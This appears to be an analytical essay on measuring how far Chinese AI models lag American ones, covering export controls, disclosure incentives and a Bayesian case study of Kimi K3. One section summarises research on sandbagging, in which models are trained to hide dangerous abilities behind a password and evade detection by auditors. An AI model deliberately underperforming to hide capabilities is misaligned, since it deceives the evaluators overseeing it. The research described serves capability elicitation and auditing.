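Alibaba and ByteDance don't release the weights of some of their models, but customers can still test those models. A government evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret has a harder time, because it has to send them to the developer's servers. Closed weights also don't imply a large lead over open Chinese models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, and Z.ai's open GLM-5.1, released about a week later, scored 149.9.

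There is less evidence about models that Chinese developers have not released in any form. In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. This suggests that officials expected some of those models to be worth protecting, but Reuters did not report how strong they were. The Straits Times, which carried the story, said the restrictions might apply only to future models. According to a summary of an earlier discussion among Chinese legal experts, one proposal was to bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use.

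On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' use of them through apps, websites or paid interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

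荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, listed three thresholds, any one of which would be enough to restrict a model's core technology: 10²⁶ computing operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by capability. Kimi K3 passes the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, and its pre-training used about a tenth of the computing threshold, but it qualifies by rank. Both models, along with the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, escape the controls in practice because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 does not, because it is closed.

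The draft could lengthen Chinese delays if developers have to wait for a licence before publishing new weights. Early signs suggest little delay. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had both done so within a week, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). But registration is only the interim rule, and a licence may take longer.

### How a seven-month lag can hide a different one

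Suppose an American developer reaches some level of capability internally at time $t_L$ and releases a model at that level $h_L$ months later. A Chinese developer reaches the same level at $t_F$ and releases after $h_F$ months. The lag that outsiders measure from the releases is

$$P = (t_F + h_F) - (t_L + h_L),$$

so the real lag between the two developers is

$$R = t_F - t_L = P + h_L - h_F.$$

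| Public lag | American developer holds back | Chinese developer holds back | Real lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |

A change in how long one side holds its models before release distorts the estimate, because it looks like a change in speed. If American developers start holding models for four months instead of one, the public lag shrinks by three months even if Chinese developers are no faster than before. Delays that are equally long on both sides don't distort the estimate, even if they are long.

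In their November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap runs from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to its paper on GLM-5.3 in September. But GLM-5.3 was out by 17 August, so the lag from announcement to launch was about four months. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February. Measured from that date, the lag is between five and six months, minus however long Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before launching it.

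The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Their conclusion still holds for this one skill after the change of dates, but only narrowly if Z.ai released its model promptly.

The real lag is probably longer than the public one, on present evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have held strong models back for weeks or months, and some indefinitely, while the only documented Chinese delay is weeks long. Chinese developers in a price war also have good reason to launch quickly. But the evidence is lopsided, because outsiders know about American internal models partly from leaks, talkative employees and accidents, such as the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models. In the July talks, Chinese officials discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. A Chinese developer could have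 a similar unreleased model without anyone abroad knowing.

### Who gains from which error

A Chinese developer has reasons to understate its chip holdings, because export controls restrict some chips, and to overstate its efficiency, because efficiency attracts customers and investors. Underreporting the computing it used serves both aims, since a developer that reports half the true amount will look twice as efficient. Beijing's draft threshold of 10²⁶ operations would give developers another reason to underreport computing, at least if they keep their weights closed.

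American developers gain if policymakers see Chinese open-weight models as copied or dangerous. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills like its own would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and counted David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics. Brockman may still be right, since GLM-5.3 also impressed government testers, who have no competing model to sell.

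A reputation for a large hidden lead helps a company that is selling shares. It helps less if the hidden models are hard to control, because that could bring regulation or delay products. The employees who spoke to Mills had a different reason to stress how powerful the models were. They feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Officials can use almost any estimate of the lag to support the policy they favour. An official who wants to restrict chip exports can cite a long lag as proof that the controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them. The House committees argued that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap" and that the gap had become dangerously small in cybersecurity. These claims are compatible, and both support the committees' case for building an American alternative and punishing distillation.

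A statement from someone with a motive to misstate may be true, but it is weaker evidence because the speaker might have said it anyway. Statements against the speaker's own interest, such as DeepSeek's warning that V4 would be slow, deserve more weight. Another example is Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August.

### When silence is informative

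The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that the silence of someone with private information can be very revealing if that person could have proved the truth without losing anything by it.

Suppose each developer knows its model's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants outsiders to believe it is high. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would estimate each model's quality at 50, the average. Any developer whose model is above 50 would then do better to publish proof. Once those developers publish, the remaining models average 25, so every developer above 25 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst models stay silent.

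Proof usually has a cost, which may be money, a secret that helps competitors, or trouble with a regulator. Let the cost be $k$ on the same scale, and let $x$ be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between speaking and silence. The silent developers are then spread evenly between 0 and $x$ and average $x/2$, so

$$x - k = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad x = 2k.$$

If disclosure costs 20, developers with a quality below 40 stay silent, and outsiders should assume that a silent developer has a quality of 20. If it costs 50 or more, no developer discloses, so silence is uninformative.

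Running a standard benchmark on a finished model takes little effort, so a developer that leaves out a test its competitors all report probably did badly on it. Disclosing an unreleased model is much riskier, because it shows competitors what is possible and may prompt a government to step in. Outsiders also don't know whether there is a model to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt lets people with bad news stay silent and be mistaken for people with no news. A developer with a secret model can likewise be mistaken for one that has none.

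Take Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 two months apart. If it takes a month to turn each finished model into a product, it has a better model in-house about half the time. Suppose it would mention such a model publicly in one case out of five. Hearing nothing should then lower an outsider's estimate from 50% only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5} \approx 44\%.$$

A developer could prove that it has 2,000 chips by letting an auditor count them, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. A company suspected of hoarding chips therefore has no simple way to clear itself, even if it's innocent.

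### Claims that outsiders can and can't check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a claim nobody can check conveys less the more the speaker's aims differ from the listener's. For example, if efficient developers always call themselves efficient, and inefficient ones do so 80% of the time, the claim raises the probability that a developer is efficient from 50% to only 56%.

| Disclosure | Whether outsiders can check it |
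|---|---|
| Parameter count of an open-weight model | Yes, by counting |
| Ability of a public model | Yes, by running their own tests |
| Proof found by an unreleased model | Yes, but not the number of attempts or the human help |
| Test scores published shortly before the weights | Yes, after a short wait |
| GPU-hours, given with model size and tokens | Partly; arithmetic can expose a figure that is too low |
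| Research spending in audited accounts | Partly; the auditor sees records that outsiders don't |
| Test scores of an unreleased model | Only if the developer gives independent testers access |
| Efficiency gain over the developer's last model | Hardly at all without the training records |
| Having no more chips, or no stronger model | No |

A claim that outsiders will soon be able to check is nearly as credible as one they can check now. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores about two weeks before the weights were due, so inflating the scores would have risked exposure soon afterward. CAISI's later test gave no sign that Z.ai had inflated its ExploitBench score.

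Anthropic gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview before announcing it, so readers don't have to rely only on the company's word for the model's scores. Model 2's scores have less support. thezvi noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the risk report but did not.

Moonshot's claim that K3's methods are 2.5 times as efficient as K2's is much harder to check. It may well be true, but Moonshot would have wanted to make a claim like it even if it weren't.

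### Models released in weakened form

A developer could also release a model that is deliberately weaker than it needs to be. OpenAI and Anthropic do this openly by limiting their models' strongest hacking abilities to approved organisations. An evaluator who knows about these restrictions can ask for a version without them, so they are less misleading than a secret weakness would be.

Developers can train a model to hide an ability. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to score normally on general tests but badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The abilities were still in the weights, however. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning such a model on a few good examples often restored a hidden ability.

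Detecting that a model is hiding abilities is harder than restoring them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team build models that hid abilities, and a second team couldn't reliably tell them from honest ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the deceptive models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

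This makes it hard to hide an ability in an open-weight model, since any rival can download the model and train it further. Hiding one in a closed model would be safer, because outsiders can't retrain it freely. But there is no public evidence that any developer, Chinese or American, has secretly weakened a release to mislead a rival. It would be an odd strategy for a company, which would lose customers to better models and could keep its secret more easily by releasing nothing. A government would have less to lose. If Beijing adopted the proposal to keep the most sensitive models at home, Chinese developers might sell weaker versions abroad, and foreign evaluators would then be testing those instead of the models kept in China.

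A weak score usually means that the developer hasn't trained the model for the task. In July, Kimi K3 failed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious kind of attack, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Moonshot could have gotten that result without hiding anything. GLM-5.3 showed that post-training alone can add a lot of this skill, so a released model's failures are a poor guide to what its developer could train it to do within two months.

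## Kimi K3 as a worked example of combining the evidence

Within two weeks of Kimi K3's launch, outsiders had almost every kind of evidence about it: Moonshot's own scores, a price list, independent rankings, a capacity shortage, a government test and then the weights. No single item was enough to establish how good the model was, but an outsider who considered them in order could have reached a fairly firm view by the end of July 2026.

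### Three hypotheses

K3 looked very close to the American leaders in programming. The main question was whether it was as close in other areas. An outsider could have compared three hypotheses.

- *Near everywhere*: K3 is within about three months of the best released American models on most demanding work.
- *Near in coding only*: K3 is within three months in programming and similar agent work, but further behind in areas such as maths and hacking.
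- *Behind everywhere*: K3 is more than three months behind in programming too, and its coding scores overstate its ability.

To update the three hypotheses by Bayes' rule, an outsider multiplies each one's probability by its *likelihood*, the chance of seeing the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so they can be written as small whole numbers. The day before the launch, the best Chinese model was about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Chinese developers had concentrated on programming and agent work. Reasonable starting probabilities are 15% for *near everywhere*, 35% for *near in coding only* and 50% for *behind everywhere*. These figures and all the likelihoods below are illustrative.

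### 16 July: Moonshot's announcement

Moonshot AI wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience." These admissions went against the company's interest, so outsiders could believe them at once.

Besides K3's total size, the announcement gave its price as $3 per million uncached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It left out the number of active parameters, the amount of training text and the chips used for training. Moonshot named chips only for some of its tests, which is not good evidence about the training chips. The launch-day version of the announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, mentioned Nvidia's H200 in a test of chip-level programming, while a version online in August referred only to "Hopper GPUs".

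scaling01 pointed out that 24 of Moonshot's 35 chosen benchmarks measured vision or agent work, that none measured hacking, and that none was a serious maths test. The coding results were strong. In the fuller table that Moonshot AI published with the weights, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine coding tests, Sol on seven and Fable on three.

Some of those wins should count for less because of problems that Moonshot disclosed. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 35, but Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback, apparently to a weaker model, on 35% of the tasks. If Fable failed all of those tasks, it solved 54% of the others. On Moonshot's own coding test, Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks.

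DeepSWE gives a cleaner comparison. K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 with the standard one on the official leaderboard, so the result didn't depend on Moonshot's software. That put K3 just above GPT-5.5, released in April, and below Fable, released in June, so on this test it was between one and three months behind.

Good coding scores are, say, twice as likely if K3 was really near the leaders in coding as if it wasn't. The lack of maths and hacking tests is also, say, twice as likely if K3 was weak in those areas. Together these raise the probability of *near in coding only* from 35% to 52% and slightly lower that of *near everywhere*, to 11%.

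### The first week: rankings and limited access

Outside rankings soon supported Moonshot's coding claims. Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects' *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that K3 ranked first for front-end web programming on Arena, second on the index of the testing company Vals AI, and third on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 made things up more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. K3 cost about $0.94 per task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Opus 4.8, so it wasn't cheap in the way DeepSeek's models had been.

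These rankings make *behind everywhere* less likely, but they barely help distinguish between the other two hypotheses because they focus heavily on coding and agent work. Caution was also sensible because few people had used the model much. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability in real work, and that nobody outside Moonshot could yet inspect the weights.

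Moonshot soon paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone, though its paid interface stayed open. Like DeepSeek's shortage in 2025, the pause is mainly evidence of how many chips Moonshot had assigned to serving customers, and has no bearing on K3's capability.

The first results outside coding were mixed. K3 was well behind on FrontierMath but did surprisingly well on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology, where it beat Opus and GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this result impressive in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. Fable refused most of the questions, so the test couldn't measure how far K3 was from the best American model.

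The maths result favours *near in coding only* over *near everywhere*, but the biology result partly offsets this. By the end of the first week, an outsider could reasonably have thought that K3 was close to the leaders in everyday programming and probably some months behind overall. The illustrative probability of *near in coding only* is then 74%.

### 23 July: the British and American assessment

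AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability a week after the launch and updated it on 12 August. Their two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
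| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), a summary of press coverage, and the other figures come from CAISI. K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model for hacking, which scored 24% and reached step 11.

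Chance can't explain the difference in full code execution. K3 succeeded in none of 41 tasks, so its true success rate was probably below 9%, against 49% for the leaders. The estimate for complete network attacks is much less precise, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That success does prove that K3 could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once it had initial access, though a real network might also have had defenders watching.

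The average step reached doesn't measure the share of the work done. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explained that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Getting from step 17 to step 28.5 is therefore harder than the 11.5-step difference suggests, and K3 may have been further behind than it looks.

The assessment had four limits that matter here.

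It covered only hacking. The chart comparing K3's "overall" hacking ability with other models' also used only ExploitBench for K3, while the other models' scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. DeepSec, an independent test on private code, had put K3 close to GPT-5.5 and a tier below Sol. A model can be fairly good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into attacks.

The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot had also warned on launch day that K3's output could become "highly unstable" if the software using it didn't pass all of its earlier reasoning back to it, and the institutes didn't report whether their software did this. The same kind of fault later reduced GLM-5.3's first ExploitBench score in Japan to almost nothing. It is unlikely to have caused a total failure here, since K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, but a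 smaller loss would have been hard to spot.

Critics also objected to the cap of 100 million tokens on each network attack. Text that the model rereads from its cache counts toward the cap, so the cap may be equivalent to only about 5 million tokens in tests that don't count cached text. The American models had the same cap, so it distorts the comparison only if K3 needed more tokens for the same work. That is plausible, because Mowshowitz had found K3 "hungry for tokens". But K3's successful run shows that 100 million tokens were enough at least once, and the cap on network attacks can't explain K3's result on ExploitBench.

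The gap looked especially wide because the American models in the comparison were the best at hacking and the institutes had switched off the models' safeguards. CAISI had separately measured Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench, only six points above K3. So K3 was well behind the leaders at building attacks, but not far behind Opus 4.8, which it had beaten on every coding test.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. If K3 had learned mostly from Claude, and Claude refuses hacking requests, K3 would have had few attacks to copy. The institutes didn't test this. K3's weakness is hardly evidence of distillation, because a developer that hadn't trained its model for hacking would get the same result.

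The assessment makes *near everywhere* very unlikely. It also raises the probability of *behind everywhere* from 18% to 26%, because building attacks draws on programming skill, and a model excellent at programming should have done better than K3 did.

### After 27 July: what the weights added

The published weights settled the number of active parameters. Multiplying K3's total size by the share of experts in use had given 50 billion, and a commenter on Mowshowitz's post had guessed 65 billion. The real figure is 104 billion. Outsiders can check it with the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently. K3 has 92 layers with 896 selectable experts each, and every expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers:

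$$92 \times 896 \times 3 \times 3{,}584 \times 3{,}072 \approx 2.72 \text{ trillion}.$$

Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, or 49 billion of these parameters. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the total as 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 57 billion outside the selectable experts. Nearly all of those are used for every token, so the active count should be about 106 billion. This matches Moonshot's figure, given the rounding in the total. The early estimates were too low mainly because they included too few parameters for the parts of the network that always run.

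The correction also raises estimates of training compute. By the $6ND$ rule, each trillion tokens of pre-training takes about $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total would be

$$6 \times (104 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

about twice V4-Pro's. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s for V3, that would take 10,000 chips about 70 days. Blackwell chips, which K3's weights later turned out to match, would be faster. The token count here is an assumption, and halving it would halve the answer.

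Outsiders could now run K3 without Moonshot. SemiAnalysis measured its speed and cost on different chips. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, had trained a coding agent on top of K3. Such work rules out the possibility that K3's ability depended on something hidden in Moonshot's own service, but it doesn't measure K3's lag.

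The technical report also made it harder to dismiss K3 as a copy. According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot itself trained nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into the released model. During training and testing, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can practise. A company that was mainly copying answers would have had little use for them. This is evidence of serious in-house work, but it doesn't show that Moonshot was independent of American models, because the teachers could have learned from Claude.

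Fable came out 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in post-training, but hardly in pre-training. Mowshowitz noted that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, and he thought distillation clearly explained some of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. Lambert thought distillation's contribution was small at most. The American security agencies' advisory in September didn't settle the question.

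Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari et al., 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, attributes a 1.25-fold gain to attention residuals, a new design feature that lets later layers draw directly on the output of earlier ones. If the gains multiply, the other changes would together have to supply a twofold gain. The 1.25 figure is probably Moonshot's own measurement, so it helps explain the claim but provides little independent confirmation.

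Later capability tests mostly fit the July picture. By September, K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's data. There was also little sign that K3 had learned Terminal-Bench's hidden grading rules, which is slight evidence that its coding scores were real.

### The updates together

| Evidence | Relative likelihoods | Near everywhere | Near in coding only | Behind everywhere |
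|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Moonshot's announcement | 1 : 2 : 1 | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| Outside rankings | 3 : 3 : 1 | 15% | 69% | 16% |
| Early maths and biology results | 1 : 2 : 2 | 8% | 74% | 18% |
| Joint hacking assessment | 1 : 4 : 6 | 2% | 72% | 26% |
| Tests after the weights came out | 1 : 3 : 2 | 1% | 80% | 19% |

The likelihoods are listed in the same order as the hypotheses. The case against *near everywhere* doesn't depend much on the starting probabilities. Someone who began at 50% for *near everywhere*, 30% for *near in coding only* and 20% for *behind everywhere* would end at 3%, 87% and 10%.

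The choice between the other two hypotheses is less certain, because all the evidence together favours *near in coding only* over *behind everywhere* by a factor of only six. A reader who distrusted Chinese coding scores enough to start at 85% for *behind everywhere* and 10% for *near in coding only* would still end at 58% for *behind everywhere*.

### Many reports, few measurements

The table has five updates, although dozens of articles about K3 appeared in July. Most of them repeated the same few measurements. For two pieces of evidence, the correct ratio between hypotheses $A$ and $B$ is

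$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid B)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, B)}.$$

If $E_2$ is a news story that repeats $E_1$, the story is equally likely under both hypotheses once $E_1$ is known. The second fraction is then 1, so the story adds no evidence.

ThreatCluster, The Decoder and TechInformed all described the joint assessment. Counting their articles as three more assessments would apply the 1 : 4 : 6 likelihoods three more times. That would put *near in coding only* at 55% instead of 80% and raise *behind everywhere* to 45%, even though no one had run another test. The assessment also counts only once, although it came from two governments. Its two tests aren't fully independent either, because a fault in how the institutes ran K3 could have lowered both scores.

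Overlap between benchmark tables is harder to notice. Moonshot took several of the scores in its table from Artificial Analysis, so the Artificial Analysis index is not fully independent confirmation of them. scaling01 first estimated K3's ECI score at 158.3 by converting its Artificial Analysis score, so the estimate added no new information about K3. A second estimate of 155.5 used results from both Epoch AI and Moonshot, including FrontierMath. An outsider who had already counted FrontierMath and Moonshot's scores should have given that estimate little extra weight. Epoch AI's September figure therefore gets less weight in the last row of the table than it would deserve alone.

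Official statements can also repeat a developer's claims. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), published two days after the launch, reported that K3 performed close to the leading closed models in evaluations. It probably relied on Moonshot's own results.

### The July judgements in hindsight

Moonshot's statement that K3 trailed Fable and Sol held up, and the company published the weights on the day it had promised. The careful July estimates of the lag also held up. Lambert had said three to five months, and Mowshowitz at least four, with a median of six. scaling01 had calculated 4.4 to 5.3 months by matching models and about six from trend lines. Epoch AI's later range of roughly three to seven months is compatible with all of these. But the July estimates drew on many of the same early results, so their agreement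 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The claim that the gap had shrunk to weeks failed as a statement about AI in general.

A week before the launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 remained months behind overall, so it didn't refute this claim, but it came much closer to the frontier than most readers of the claim would have expected. Its developer also turned out to have access to Blackwell chips.

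Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. The evidence for this is still thin for K3 itself but better for its successor, K3.1 Pro, which showed signs of having adapted to both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE.

The joint assessment's finding that K3 was poor at building attacks also stands, but using that finding to judge Chinese developers as a group was a mistake. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 less than a month later, and it scored nearly twice as high as K3 on ExploitBench.
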